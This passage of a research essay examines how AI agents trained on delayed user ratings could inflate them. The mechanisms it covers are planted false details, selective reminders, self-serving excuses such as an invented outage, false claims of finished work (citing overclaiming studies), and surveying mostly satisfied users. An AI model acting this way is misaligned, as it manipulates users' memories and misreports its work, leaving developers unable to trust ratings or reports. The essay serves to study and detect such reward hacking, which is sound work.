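| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Right after the conversation, the average person who had talked to the generative chatbot accepted 1.8 of the five details.

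More than half of the immediate effect came from the questions. The scripted chatbot produced 16 percentage points more false memories than asking no questions, and the language model's praise and elaboration added about 10 more. The difference between the scripted chatbot and the written survey could be due to chance, so a chat window by itself seems to have little effect.

The chatbot's praise could also pressure participants. One participant told the chatbot they weren't sure any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this didn't match its records and that only a few people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported seeing it.

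Chan and colleagues suggest that the group without misleading questions made more errors after a week because people confuse the sources of their memories more as time passes. The first memory test may also have contributed, since it asked everyone about things like the tattoo. If so, a detailed survey early in the month could introduce ideas that users mistake for memories on day 30.

The generative chatbot's lead over that group shrank from 25.6 points to 16.4. This is mildly encouraging for delayed ratings, because training can exploit only the gap. However, nobody measured the gap after a month, and this chatbot spoke to people only once. An assistant that talked to users every week could keep renewing the effect.

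People who talked to the generative chatbot were also about twice as confident in their false memories as people who got no misleading questions. Some of that difference remained a week later.

### False details in articles and pictures

In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn and colleagues made the misinformation less obvious by mixing it with accurate points about an article. Participants read about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK. According to Hedrih's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (2026), each of the five conditions had 36 people. One group got no further information, one read an honest summary by GPT-4o, one read a misleading summary by GPT-4o, one discussed the article with an honest GPT-4o chatbot, and one discussed it with a misleading GPT-4o chatbot.

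The misleading discussion produced the most false memories, far more than the honest one, so talking about the article with an AI doesn't by itself explain the effect. The misleading summary raised false memories only slightly, and Hedrih reports that the rise could have been due to chance. For the Spanish learner, this suggests that a false detail in a weekly note she skims is less dangerous than the same detail in a conversation about how her lessons are going. But the researchers tested memory right after the discussion, and the participants had no personal stake in the articles.

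Pictures may change what users remember more effectively than notes do. An agent that books holidays could send its users an album afterwards, with the photographs edited to make the skies slightly bluer. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people 24 photographs, had them play Pac-Man for two minutes, and then showed them a second set of images. Depending on the group, people saw the same photographs again, the same set with half the photographs edited by AI, or five-second AI videos made from either of those sets. The edits included making a bride smile and adding a military vehicle.

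When the researchers asked about the original photographs, people who had seen the originals twice gave false answers 18.9% of the time. The rate was 31.4% for people who had seen edited photographs and 38.7% for people who had seen videos of the edited photographs. For people who had seen videos of the unedited photographs, it was 23.7%, which was not clearly different from the rate for those who had seen the originals twice. Part of the effect of editing may arise because the comparison group saw the originals a second time, which would have refreshed their memory.

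Everyone in the study saw a label saying that the second set was "enhanced", but the label didn't prevent the errors. They knew that AI had processed the pictures but not what it had changed. A similar label on a holiday album probably wouldn't prevent errors either.

### When nobody tells the AI to mislead

In these AI experiments, the researchers chose the false details and arranged for people to encounter them. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to ordinary use in *Tell Me What I Missed*. Twenty-eight people watched a 36-second recording of an apparent robbery, wrote a witness statement with GPT-4's help, and took a memory test an hour later. Thirteen used standard GPT-4, and the other fifteen used a version set up to ask open questions, following official guidance on interviewing witnesses.

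Both groups remembered the facts equally well, with average scores of 24.23 and 24.20 out of 50, but the people who used ordinary GPT-4 judged the intruder more harshly. A rating is also a judgement, so a result like this would mean an agent could shift ratings without changing users' memory of the facts.

I wouldn't put much weight on this result, though. Zhou and colleagues compared the groups on four kinds of judgement and found a difference in one (p = 0.043). If the four were independent and GPT-4 had no effect on any of them, at least one would still pass the usual 0.05 threshold about 19% of the time. No group wrote its statement without AI, so we also can't tell whether GPT-4 made people harsher or the open questions made them milder.

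An agent trained on ratings might learn to agree with people and build on their answers, as Chan and colleagues told their chatbot to do. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT‑4o shows that models can learn something like this when users' clicks are part of the reward. Training wouldn't obviously teach the agent to introduce false details, which in the robbery experiment came from the researchers' questions.

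Users can supply falsehoods themselves. If the learner says she thinks she did the restaurant dialogue without hints, an agreeable assistant will tell her that she did, and that it was impressive. If she says she thinks she needed ten, it has a reason to check the log and correct her. The assistant then reinforces only the mistakes that flatter her. *OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for assistants that keep notes on their users, includes questions of roughly this kind, in which the user casually mentions a memory that the test's designers invented, to see whether the assistant goes along with it. An agent could also avoid falsehoods and rely on true but selective reminders.

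### From a false detail to a better rating

None of these AI experiments measured how much people thought an agent had helped them. Chan and colleagues found no clear link between how willing participants were to recommend the AI and how many false memories they formed. But that chatbot was playing a police interviewer, not helping participants, so this is weak evidence about assistants that do help their users.

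The participants also had no reason to care whether a robber had a tattoo. People probably remember their own lives better than a stranger's robbery, but older experiments suggest that personal involvement doesn't protect memory much. Loftus and colleagues describe military personnel who went through a highly stressful 30-minute interrogation as part of their training. Misinformation afterwards still altered their memory of it, including who had interrogated them. In another experiment, people played a card game and then saw doctored footage of themselves cheating. Many came to believe they had cheated, and some signed statements admitting it.

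Getting people to remember an entirely invented event is harder, and researchers disagree about how often it works. In the "lost in the mall" experiment, about a quarter of participants came to remember all or part of a childhood incident the researchers had made up with a relative's help. A replication published in 2023 found 35%. Critics reanalyzed the replication's data and concluded that none of the participants had formed a fully false memory, according to Neuroscience News' *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought*. Many had described real events or expressed serious doubts. Defenders of the original work answer that false memories normally contain pieces of real ones.

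This dispute matters less for ratings than it does in court, because an agent can get a better rating if the learner remembers a mediocre lesson as good, without her having to remember a lesson that never took place.

Even then, the effect on the rating could be small. Suppose she rates her month by averaging twenty remembered moments, which come out at 3 stars. The assistant slips five flattering false details into its messages, and they take hold at the rate Chan and colleagues found after a week. That gives her about 0.8 more false memories than she would have had anyway. If each counts as a five-star moment, her rating becomes

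$$\frac{20\times 3+0.8\times 5}{20.8}\approx 3.08,$$

an increase of less than a tenth of a star. Training on many thousands of ratings could still reinforce a difference that small, but the agent would probably gain more by other means, such as choosing an easier course.

However, a single false detail could matter much more if the user's whole rating depends on it. If the agent tells a Spanish learner "In week one you couldn't count to ten" and she believes it, she will credit the course with all the Spanish she already knew.

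### What users can still check on day 30

The customer who bought a television can check whether it has 8K instead of relying on her memory. Users can also check a plane ticket, a refund or a repaired tap when the survey arrives, so an agent that misdescribes the result will probably get caught.

Other results are over by the time the user gives a rating. A hotel guest heard the street noise during her stay, so it belonged to the visible share of the outcome. A month later she has only her memory of it, and a cheerful message about her "peaceful stay" could more easily change what she remembers. The same applies to how long a user waited on hold, how often the agent had to redo a booking, and how much a user's knee hurt before starting the exercises. It also applies to what the agent said on day 1, given how rarely people in the choice-blindness experiment objected when they saw the wrong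 text.

The language course falls somewhere in between. The learner can check her present Spanish by trying to order a coffee, but she can't check how she spoke a month ago. She should be easy to mislead about one lesson out of thirty, because the lessons blur together. It should be much harder to convince her that she enjoyed the whole month if she dreaded class every morning, since she has thirty memories to the contrary. The experiments didn't test this directly, but it follows from the idea that people reject misinformation when they notice that it conflicts with what they remember.

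### An experiment without any training

Researchers could test the link between false memories and ratings without training an agent. They could enrol 1,200 people in the same 30-day language course, test them at the start and end, and log every lesson. A third of the people would hear nothing from the assistant during the month. Another third would chat with it each week about what the log showed. The final third would have the same chats, with a few harmless but flattering false details mixed in.

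On day 30, everyone would rate the assistant's help and then take a memory test, so that the test couldn't influence the rating. Researchers would check the memories against the log to find false ones, and use the language tests to see whether the chats had changed how much people learned. If ratings typically vary by about one star from person to person, 400 people per group would usually be enough to detect a difference of a fifth of a star.

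The main comparison is between the two groups that chatted. If both learned the same amount but the group that heard false details gave higher ratings, an agent could inflate delayed ratings by giving users false details. If that group misremembered its lessons but gave the same ratings, false memories would be a minor problem for delayed ratings, even if they are easy to create. Varying the week in which the false details appear would show whether memories of older lessons are easier to change, and having half the participants bet on their memories would distinguish what they believe from what they only repeat.

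## How selective reminders affect recall

An assistant can influence what a user remembers without saying anything false. Suppose ten of the Spanish learner's twenty sessions went well and ten went badly, and every Friday her assistant sends a summary that accurately describes good sessions and omits the bad ones.

Recalling something makes it easier to recall later. It can also make related memories harder to recall, an effect psychologists call retrieval-induced forgetting. Summaries that mention only good sessions could therefore strengthen a user's memory of those sessions and, under some conditions, weaken their memory of the bad ones.

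### Practising half a list

*Remembering Can Cause Forgetting* (Anderson, Bjork and Bjork, 1994) introduced the procedure that most later experiments follow. Thirty-six students studied 48 word pairs, six from each of eight categories, for five seconds each. Each pair consisted of a category and one of its members, such as "fruit, orange" or "tree, hickory".

They then practised three of the six words in four of the categories. For example, a page showed "fruit" and the letters "or", and the student had ten seconds to come up with "orange". They practised each of these words three times. After 20 minutes of unrelated reasoning problems, the students took a surprise test. They saw each category name and had 30 seconds to write down all the words they remembered from it.

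| Kind of word | Example, for a student who practised fruit but not trees | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | orange | 73.6% |
| Left out, in a practised category | banana | 37.5% |
| In a category with no practice | hickory | 48.4% |

The students did not practise the words in the second or third row, and the researchers rotated words between the roles. The 11-point gap between those rows must therefore come from practising other words in the same category.

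Students still remembered more words from a practised category (about 3.3 of the six) than from an unpractised one (2.9). Practice increased the number of words they remembered but made those words less representative of what they had studied.

Recall fell most for words that came to mind easily, dropping 15.7 points for common members of a category and 6.3 for less common ones. If lessons behave like words, recall would fall most for the bad session that the learner thinks of first.

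### When the forgetting appears

Murayama, Miyatsu and colleagues (2014) combined 512 samples in *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval* and found that practising some words reduced recall of related ones by an average of 0.35 standard deviations, or about nine percentage points. The loss was 11 points when people could recall the words in any order and 5 points when the researchers controlled the order. People tend to recall practised words first, which interferes with recalling the rest. A survey that asks how much the assistant helped this month doesn't control the order either, so the good sessions the assistant has reminded users about will probably come to mind first.

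In 17 of the samples, people reread some of the words instead of recalling them, and the effect on their memory of the other words was too small to distinguish from zero. A learner who reads "You ordered a whole meal in Spanish on Tuesday" doesn't have to recall it herself, so an ordinary written summary may strengthen her memory of the good sessions without weakening her memory of the bad ones. An assistant that asks her "What went well this week?" makes her recall the good sessions, which is more likely to make her forget the bad ones.

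Connections between memories also protect them from being forgotten. Murayama and colleagues found no forgetting when people studied a text whose parts fitted together, but they found some when researchers had broken up the text. If the learner thinks of that meal as the reward for three miserable sessions on food vocabulary, a reminder of the meal may also remind them how miserable the sessions were.

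### Suppressed or crowded out

Psychologists disagree about why practicing "orange" makes "banana" harder to recall. On the inhibition account, the practice cue "fruit, or" also brings banana to mind, and the mind suppresses banana to reach orange, which weakens the memory of banana. On the competition account, the memory of banana is intact, but practice has tied orange so closely to "fruit" that orange interferes with recalling banana during the test.

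Competition from the practised words may not explain all of the forgetting. If it did, strengthening those words more should make the others harder to recall, but Murayama and colleagues found this relationship only in experiments that did not control the order of recall. Forgetting also occurred after practice that could not succeed, in which people looked for a fruit beginning with "wo". It occurred too, though more weakly, when the test used a new cue, such as "monkey" for banana.

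These results favour inhibition, but some experiments also found forgetting after people practised recalling the category from the word, which shouldn't require them to suppress other fruits. Murayama and colleagues conclude that the evidence mostly supports inhibition, and both processes may contribute.

The dispute affects how much a better survey question could improve a delayed rating. A specific question, such as "What happened in the lesson on the past tense?", should help the learner recall the bad sessions if the good ones merely crowd them out, but should help less if recalling the good sessions has suppressed memories of the bad ones.

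### Days, weeks and the date of the survey

Experiments disagree about whether the forgetting lasts beyond a day. Storm, Bjork and Bjork (2012), in *On the durability of retrieval-induced forgetting*, gave 64 students five rounds of practice. The loss was 15.3 points after five minutes and still 8.9 points after a week.

In *Items that are Subject to Retrieval-induced Forgetting show Slowed Forgetting over Time*, Meixensperger and Bäuml ran two experiments with 320 people and three rounds of practice. People recalled the left-out words less well than the comparison words after a minute and after four hours, but there was no clear difference after a day or a week. The gap closed because people forgot the left-out words more slowly than the comparison words. The advantage of the practised words did not shrink detectably over the week.

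The extra rounds may explain part of the disagreement, but Storm and colleagues also ran a three-round version and found a loss of 5.3 points after a week. When Murayama and colleagues excluded studies of texts from the meta-analysis, the effect was about as large after a day or more as on the same day, though only 21 samples tested the longer delay.

None of these experiments spread the practice over a month, as weekly summaries would. An agent could also benefit from a short-lived effect if, a few hours before the survey arrives on day 30, it asked the learner what she is proudest of.

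### Forgetting what someone else leaves out

An assistant often remembers things for the user. *Silence Is Not Golden* (Cuc, Koppel and Hirst, 2007) tested whether hearing someone else recall some things can make a listener forget others. Pairs of people studied the same words, and then one practised recalling some of them aloud while the other listened. Listeners who had to judge whether the speaker was right also forgot the words the speaker left out, but those who judged only how smoothly the speaker answered did not.

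This probably happens because people search their own memory when they check someone else's. In another of the experiments, 20 pairs of people retold a story about a boy's day in free conversation. Afterwards, speakers and listeners were worse at recalling unmentioned events from the episodes they had discussed than events from episodes that never came up.

Abel and Bäuml (2020) got a similar result with word lists in *Retrieval-induced forgetting in a social context*. Listeners recalled 49% of the left-out words and 60% of the comparison words, while speakers recalled 46% and 57%. On tests that showed people the words and asked whether they recognised them, the effect was smaller in listeners than in speakers. Abel and Bäuml think inhibition plays a smaller part in listeners. If so, specific survey questions should work better for users who only followed the assistant's account.

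The effect also occurs in memories of real events, which are closer to a month of someone's life than word lists are. *Forgetting the unforgettable through conversation* reports it for people's memories of the September 11 attacks, and *Forgetting Our Personal Past* (Stone, Barnier and colleagues, 2012) reports it for people's memories of their own lives.

The speakers in these experiments were people, and users may not react the same way to an AI's summary. If they do, a learner who checks every line of her summary against her memory could forget more of her bad sessions than one who skims it.

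### From recall to judgement

Forgetting some bad sessions won't raise the learner's rating of the course if she formed her opinion of it during those sessions. In one experiment, people learned the traits of several individuals and then practised recalling the neutral traits. They forgot some of the good or bad traits, but their likeability ratings of the individuals did not change. They had probably formed their impressions early and kept them after forgetting some of the reasons for them.

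Choices seem more sensitive to selective reminders. *Inhibition as an adaptive mechanism in memory-based choices* (2009) reports two experiments in which recall and choice followed similar patterns. When practice did not make memories compete, people showed no forgetting and no bias in their choices.

Research on advertising comes closer to product ratings, but it measures memory. *Retrieval-Induced Forgetting for Multiple Products Advertised By the Same Celebrity* (Takahashi and Ariga, 2026) found retrieval-induced forgetting among products advertised by the same celebrity. The result doesn't show whether people thought worse of the products they forgot or better of the ones they remembered.

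The likeability and choice results may differ because forgetting matters more when people form a judgement on the spot. The learner has probably had an opinion of her lessons all month. But she may never have considered how much the assistant's advice helped until the survey arrived, so she has to answer from whatever she can recall.

### Ten good sessions and ten bad ones

Suppose she does exactly that. She counts each good session she remembers as five stars and each bad one as one star, and takes the average. If she remembers $G$ good sessions and $B$ bad ones, her rating is

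$$\frac{5G+B}{G+B}.$$

We can use the recall rates that Anderson, Bjork and Bjork found for words to estimate how well she would remember the sessions. This generously assumes that the summaries together cover all ten good sessions and improve recall as much as practice did in the study.

| | Good sessions recalled | Bad sessions recalled | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No summaries | 4.8 | 4.8 | 3.00 |
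| Summaries strengthen the good sessions | 7.4 | 4.8 | 3.41 |
| They also weaken the bad ones | 7.4 | 3.8 | 3.65 |

Most of the increase in the rating comes from strengthening users' memory of the good sessions. Selective summaries could therefore still raise the rating even if retrieval-induced forgetting is gone within a day, as Meixensperger and Bäuml found.

The evidence supports the claim that she will recall the good sessions more easily, since practice helped memory in many experiments and the benefit lasted at least a week. The ratings in the last column are conjecture. They depend on her averaging the sessions she can recall, and the likeability experiment suggests that people don't always do so. Also, when people in the four-week study of happiness later summed up how happy they had been, their answers followed the average of their reports at the time fairly closely. A lasting change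 in the rating is even more speculative, because the effect on her opinion would have to continue after the summaries stopped.

Assistants that store a user's history can remind selectively on a larger scale, because they have hundreds of true events to choose from. An assistant might send a user a message on the anniversary of her first conversation in Spanish, but it is unlikely to send one about the hotel booking it got wrong. By then she has forgotten most of that month, so one vivid reminder could make up much of what she remembers about it.

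Training on ratings could produce this slant without anyone designing it, if messages about successes tend to precede higher ratings.

### Reminders that correct a rating

A one-sided reminder can also correct a one-sided memory. Suppose the learner's last week went badly, and on day 30 she remembers eight of the bad sessions but only three of the good ones. By the same formula, she rates the month 2.1 stars, although it was worth 3. If a cheerful summary reminds her of four more good sessions, her rating rises to 2.9, which is closer to the truth.

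Users also forget benefits that took them no effort. If the assistant cancelled a duplicate subscription on day 3, the user will save money every month and probably never think about it again. Reminding her of the cancellation before the survey gives her a fact she needs to rate the assistant fairly.

An agent trained on ratings benefits from correcting a user's memory only when the correction raises the rating. If the learner remembers her Spanish on day 1 as worse than it was, showing her the first test score would make her rating more accurate but lower, because she would see that she had improved less than she thought. Training would therefore make the agent more likely to send the message about the subscription and less likely to send the one about the test score.

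A developer can look for this by testing whether the reminders are a fair sample of events. The test needs a log of what happened, with each event classed as good or bad by some rule that doesn't depend on the agent, but it doesn't require measuring anyone's memory. Suppose the four weekly summaries mention two different sessions each. If the assistant picked eight of the twenty sessions at random, the chance that all eight would be good is

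$$\binom{10}{8}\bigg/\binom{20}{8}=\frac{45}{125{,}970},$$

or about 1 in 2,800. One user with eight good sessions in her summaries is already strong evidence of selection, and a developer could detect a much milder slant by pooling thousands of users.

A fair summary might also keep users from forgetting bad sessions faster than they otherwise would, even if it gives those sessions only a line or two. In the experiment by Storm and colleagues, the students saw half of the left-out words again between rounds of practice, for one second each time. For those words, the forgetting disappeared, both after five minutes and after a week.

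Counting the good and bad events in a summary won't catch every slant, because a good session can get three paragraphs and a bad one half a sentence. A fair sample can also miss the most important event. If an assistant makes twenty purchases in a month and pays twice for one of them, a summary of five purchases picked at random has a 75% chance of leaving out the double payment.

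## How users assign credit and blame for results

The Spanish learner may remember every lesson correctly on day 30 and still misjudge how much her assistant helped. Suppose her test score rose by 12 points, but she also moved in with a Spanish flatmate on day 5. The two tests measure how much she improved, but not how much of the improvement came from the course.

### A rating as a causal judgment

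To rate an agent's help, a user has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the agent. If $Y_1$ is her result with the advice and $Y_0$ is the result she would have had without it, the actual benefit is $Y_1-Y_0$. She can observe $Y_1$, but nobody can observe $Y_0$, so she has to use a guess, $\hat Y_0$. Even if she knows her result exactly, her estimate of the benefit will be off by

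$$(Y_1-\hat Y_0)-(Y_1-Y_0)=Y_0-\hat Y_0.$$

Suppose a user gains 12 points during a course with an AI assistant, but would have gained 8 of them anyway by talking to her flatmate. The course added 4 points. If the assistant convinces her that she would have learned nothing without it, she will give it credit for all 12.

Credit is harder to divide when causes work only in combination. Suppose a student gained 12 points because she took a course and practised every night, and either one alone would have gained her nothing. Then the course and the practice each made a difference of 12 points, so the assistant can truthfully credit whichever one will get it a better rating.

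### What an agent can say about a result

After a success, the assistant can say that its plan worked and leave out the flatmate. After a failure, it can blame a busy month at work or the six lessons the user skipped. It can also avoid blame by giving advice so broad that any result fits it. If it tells her to practise regularly without overdoing it, it can say that she followed the advice if she improves, or that she practised too little or too much if she doesn't.

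An agent can also give the user credit for work the agent did, for example by saying "You did this yourself." This makes the agent's contribution look smaller, but it may please the user enough to raise the rating. If it does, training would favour such remarks.

Making excuses for bad results can reduce an agent's reward for improving its advice. Suppose half of all learners pass a Spanish test, and users give five stars if they pass and one if they fail, for an average of 3. Better advice that raises the pass rate to 60% raises the average to 3.4. If the agent instead uses excuses to persuade failing users to give three stars, the average rises to 4, though no one has learned more Spanish. Improving the advice as well then raises the average only to 4.2, a gain of 0.2 stars instead of 0.4.

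### Credit for success, blame for failure

People tend to credit their successes to their own ability and effort and blame their failures on circumstances, a pattern psychologists call the self-serving bias. Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, studied this bias with a touchscreen game in which players had 800 milliseconds to hit a cartoon mole. In some stretches of the game, players succeeded by hitting close to the mole's centre, and in others the feedback was random. Players were not told when the rule changed. After each hit, they said whether the result came from skill or chance. They were right 65% of the time, but they chose skill much more often after a success than after a failure. The researchers' model of these choices suggested that players overestimated their aim, and that this mattered more than any tendency to give good news extra weight.

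Unlike the mole players, students in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026) could blame a helper. They answered reasoning questions, some of them with ChatGPT's help. They then learned whether each answer was correct and rated, from 1 to 7, how much the result was due to their ability, their effort, the AI's advice and the difficulty of the task. Ren's index of self-serving bias averages how much more students credited themselves than outside causes after correct answers, and how much more they blamed outside causes than themselves after wrong ones. The bias was small, at 0.42 points, for students who used ChatGPT freely. It was half that, 0.21 points, for students who first answered three short questions, such as what would make them reject ChatGPT's recommendation. The index combines the AI's advice with task difficulty, so it doesn't show how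 much of the blame fell on the AI.

Other studies found no such bias or found the reverse. For *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, Jia, Wu and Sundar sent 31 students on a treasure hunt with a navigation app, then randomly told each student that they had ranked either first or 68th out of 74. The ranking did not significantly affect how much control the students said they'd had or how deliberately they thought the app had acted, though 31 people are too few to rule out an effect. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants held themselves more responsible when their partner was an AI than when it was a person, apparently because they saw the AI as less autonomous.

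Users' bias matters more for training if it varies with what the agent does, and blame also seems to depend on the agent's role. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an experiment in which people worked with a robot called Nao. After a failure, they mostly blamed themselves if the robot was their subordinate or equal, and mostly blamed the robot if it was their supervisor. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues found in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* that observers blame a person more for an AI's mistake if the person had the option to take control, even without enough time to use it. An assistant that acts like a subordinate and asks "Shall I go ahead?" before every purchase might therefore get less blame when a purchase goes wrong. However, the second study covered only observers, and users may judge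 their own part differently.

A user also has to work out which of many decisions caused the result. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played a naval game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. After a bad game, players often changed decisions that had little to do with the loss and tended to blame one of the two advisers. No group got immediate feedback on each decision, so we can't tell how much the delay contributed. A month of ordinary life contains many more possible causes than these games, which lasted seven minutes at most.

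### Remembering whose idea it was

Users can also forget what the AI contributed. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people to come up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then write a sentence about each idea. A chatbot helped with half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, participants saw their sentences again, mixed with unfamiliar ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether AI had helped with the idea and whether it had helped with the sentence.

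| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Alone | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When people had put an AI-assisted idea into their own words, they were worse than chance at identifying where it came from, because they usually thought the idea was theirs alone. Their confidence in these answers averaged 80 out of 100 and was hardly higher when they were right.

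When the AI had helped write the sentence, people also credited it with 36% of the ideas they had come up with alone, so vanity doesn't explain the whole pattern. The second test showed only the sentences, and more than half of the participants said they had used clues such as writing style. The AI therefore got more credit for an idea if it had helped with the wording, whoever had the idea.

Suppose the learner has to email her Spanish landlord. She may write the email herself using a phrase the assistant suggested, and later remember the phrase as her own. If the assistant writes the email from her idea, she may credit it with the idea too. An agent trained on delayed ratings could therefore get higher ratings by writing the email itself, even when a hint would teach her more. This is an inference, because Zindulka and colleagues didn't ask anyone how much the chatbot had helped.

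### Apologies and excuses

When a user blames the agent, it can try to win back her trust. Researchers who study robots' mistakes mostly compare apologies, denials, explanations and promises, and *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes the results as mixed.

*When Robots Say No* (2025) reviews several of these experiments. In one, an apology helped when people blamed the error on a lack of competence. In another, which used a navigation task, trust recovered best after an explanation based on external factors and worst after one based on a problem with integrity. When a robot kept making mistakes, none of the four responses restored trust to its original level.

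*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) cites an experiment in which robots kept more trust by accepting responsibility ("There was a failure in my speech module") than by shifting the blame. In the paper's own study, participants compared apologies from chatbots. Many preferred apologies that explained the error or showed empathy, partly because these matched their view of who was accountable. When the chatbot had made something up, participants had no clear preference among the apologies, and they said this kind of error was the most likely to make them stop using it.

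These results suggest that the wording of an excuse can matter, though none of them shows that a particular excuse would raise a rating a month later. A false excuse that persuades users as well as a true one would earn the same rating. If the course's website really was down for a week, the assistant should say so, but training on ratings alone would reward it equally for inventing the outage.

### Claiming work that wasn't done

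An agent doesn't need an excuse if the user believes it finished the job, as users of the simulated booking agent did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, sets of files to review for tasks such as a security audit. The files fitted within each model's limits, and the instructions didn't pressure the agents to lie. A file counted as covered if the agent read even one distinctive line of it.

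In tests by Smyth and colleagues, agents failed to cover every file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs they falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% they didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that covered every file. The researchers designed the tasks to be demanding, so the rates don't apply to agents' work in general.

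Training may reward agents for appearing to finish a task, since an evaluator may prefer a report that claims full coverage to one that admits a gap. OpenAI had tried to reduce false claims from its earlier o3 model, partly by rewarding it for admitting failure on impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports that coding agents wrote in real programming sessions against records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports.

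Users notice some of these claims. In one case, an agent reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14, and the user asked how that could have happened. The right number was 10. When a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the error, sorting it out took another 4.3 messages from the user on average. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions, so getting caught probably lowers an agent's ratings.

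The number of false claims that users miss is harder to estimate. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, counted only problems that developers visibly objected to. Their figures imply about 18 objections to inaccurate reports per 100 sessions. Yang and colleagues examined only one report per session and found false or unsupported claims in 37 of every 100 reports. Developers therefore seem not to object to many such claims, although the studies used different methods and a developer can notice an error and fix it without commenting.

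Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated misreported actions among the more serious and harder-to-notice failures. When asked at the start to recall a time an agent had let them down, only 36 described a specific failure of the kind the researchers were studying. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, but 13 of the 16 people who later read a description of it said they had experienced it. Asking users only how the assistant did this month would probably miss many failures they had noticed.

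When an agent misses a defect, the user may also blame the wrong thing. If the agent said it had checked every file and the software breaks three weeks later, the user has a reason to look for the cause elsewhere.

### When a shift of credit is fair

A tutor who tells a learner that her practice paid off may be right, for example if she needed both the course and the practice. The remark may also encourage her to keep practising after the course ends, which crediting the tutor's plan might not do. Blaming the learner can be accurate too. If she skipped twenty of thirty lessons, her results are weak evidence about the course. A developer who penalised every remark that credits or blames the learner would discourage some good teaching.

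A comparison group can help show how much credit an assistant deserves. Suppose a developer randomly gives 100 of 200 learners an assistant's plan for passing a test, and 60 of them pass, compared with 50 of the other 100. If the plan never makes anyone fail, about 50 of the 60 would have passed without it. An assistant that tells all 60 "my plan got you through" is therefore wrong about five times out of six, though the developer can't tell from the comparison which ten or so learners the plan helped.

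The same design can test excuses for poor results. If only 45 of the advised learners pass, the assistant can't blame the shortfall on busy months at work, because random assignment makes busy months about equally common in both groups. The comparison has to include learners who ignored the advice, because those who follow it closely are probably more diligent and might have done better anyway.

A developer can also make the agent forecast the result in advance. On day 1, the assistant would record the learner's chance of passing with the course and without it. It then couldn't reinterpret vague advice to fit whatever happened, or claim after a failure that its forecast depended on a lesson she skipped, if it never stated that condition. One way to score such a forecast $p$ is $(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if she passes and 0 if she fails, and lower scores are better. If her real chance is 60%,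 a forecast of 60% scores 0.24 on average and an inflated 90% scores 0.33.

An accurate forecast doesn't show that the course helped, since she might have been just as likely to pass without it. The developer would need the comparison group to check the second forecast. Scoring only the forecasts would also favour giving learners easy goals, because those results are the easiest to predict.

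## Who is asked for a rating, and when

An assistant that decides which users get the survey can raise its average rating without changing what anyone remembers or believes. Suppose 100 people use it to prepare for a Spanish test. Sixty pass and would give it 4.5 stars, and forty fail and would give it 2, so the average over everyone is 3.5. If the assistant asks 90% of those who passed and 30% of those who failed, and everyone it asks replies, the developer sees 54 ratings of 4.5 and 12 ratings of 2:

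$$\frac{54\times 4.5+12\times 2}{66}\approx 4.05$$

To earn 4.05 while asking everyone, the assistant would have to get 82 people through the test instead of 60.

An agent in charge of soliciting ratings can vary whom it asks, when it asks, what happens just before, and how it words the question.

### Whom the agent asks

Let $p$ be a user's chance of being asked and replying, and $r$ the rating she would give. With many users, the average that the developer sees is close to

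$$\bar r+\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(p,r)}{\bar p},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\bar p$ are averages over all users. In the example, the covariance is 0.36 and $\bar p$ is 0.66, which gives the extra 0.55 stars. Asking only half the users does no harm if a coin toss picks them, because the covariance is then zero. The error also depends on the ratio between the groups rather than on how many people reply. A survey that gets answers from 3% of the people who passed and 1% of those who failed is off by the same 0.55 stars.

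An agent could learn to ask for ratings selectively without planning to. Suppose it chooses at the end of each job whether to send the survey, and the developer leaves unrated jobs out of the training data. Training would then make the agent more likely to send a survey after a success, which brings an above-average rating, and less likely to send one after a failure, which brings a below-average rating. The developer could instead count every missing rating as one star. The agent would then gain by asking everyone, since even two stars from an unhappy user would be better than no reply, but it would also gain by pestering people until they reply.

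Some evidence from hotels suggests that ratings rise when the business being rated sends the request. Wang (2026) describes an analysis of more than 700,000 reviews of over 500 hotels, some of which began using a TripAdvisor tool to email guests asking for reviews. Expedia had no such tool, so the researchers could compare the same hotels on both sites. Hotels that used the tool got 34.3% more reviews a month on TripAdvisor, and their average rating rose by 0.151 stars. The rise was largest for cheaper, less popular and lower-rated hotels.

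The requests may have reached happier guests, or happier guests may have been more willing to answer them. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, the emails raised the ratings with no improvement to the rooms.

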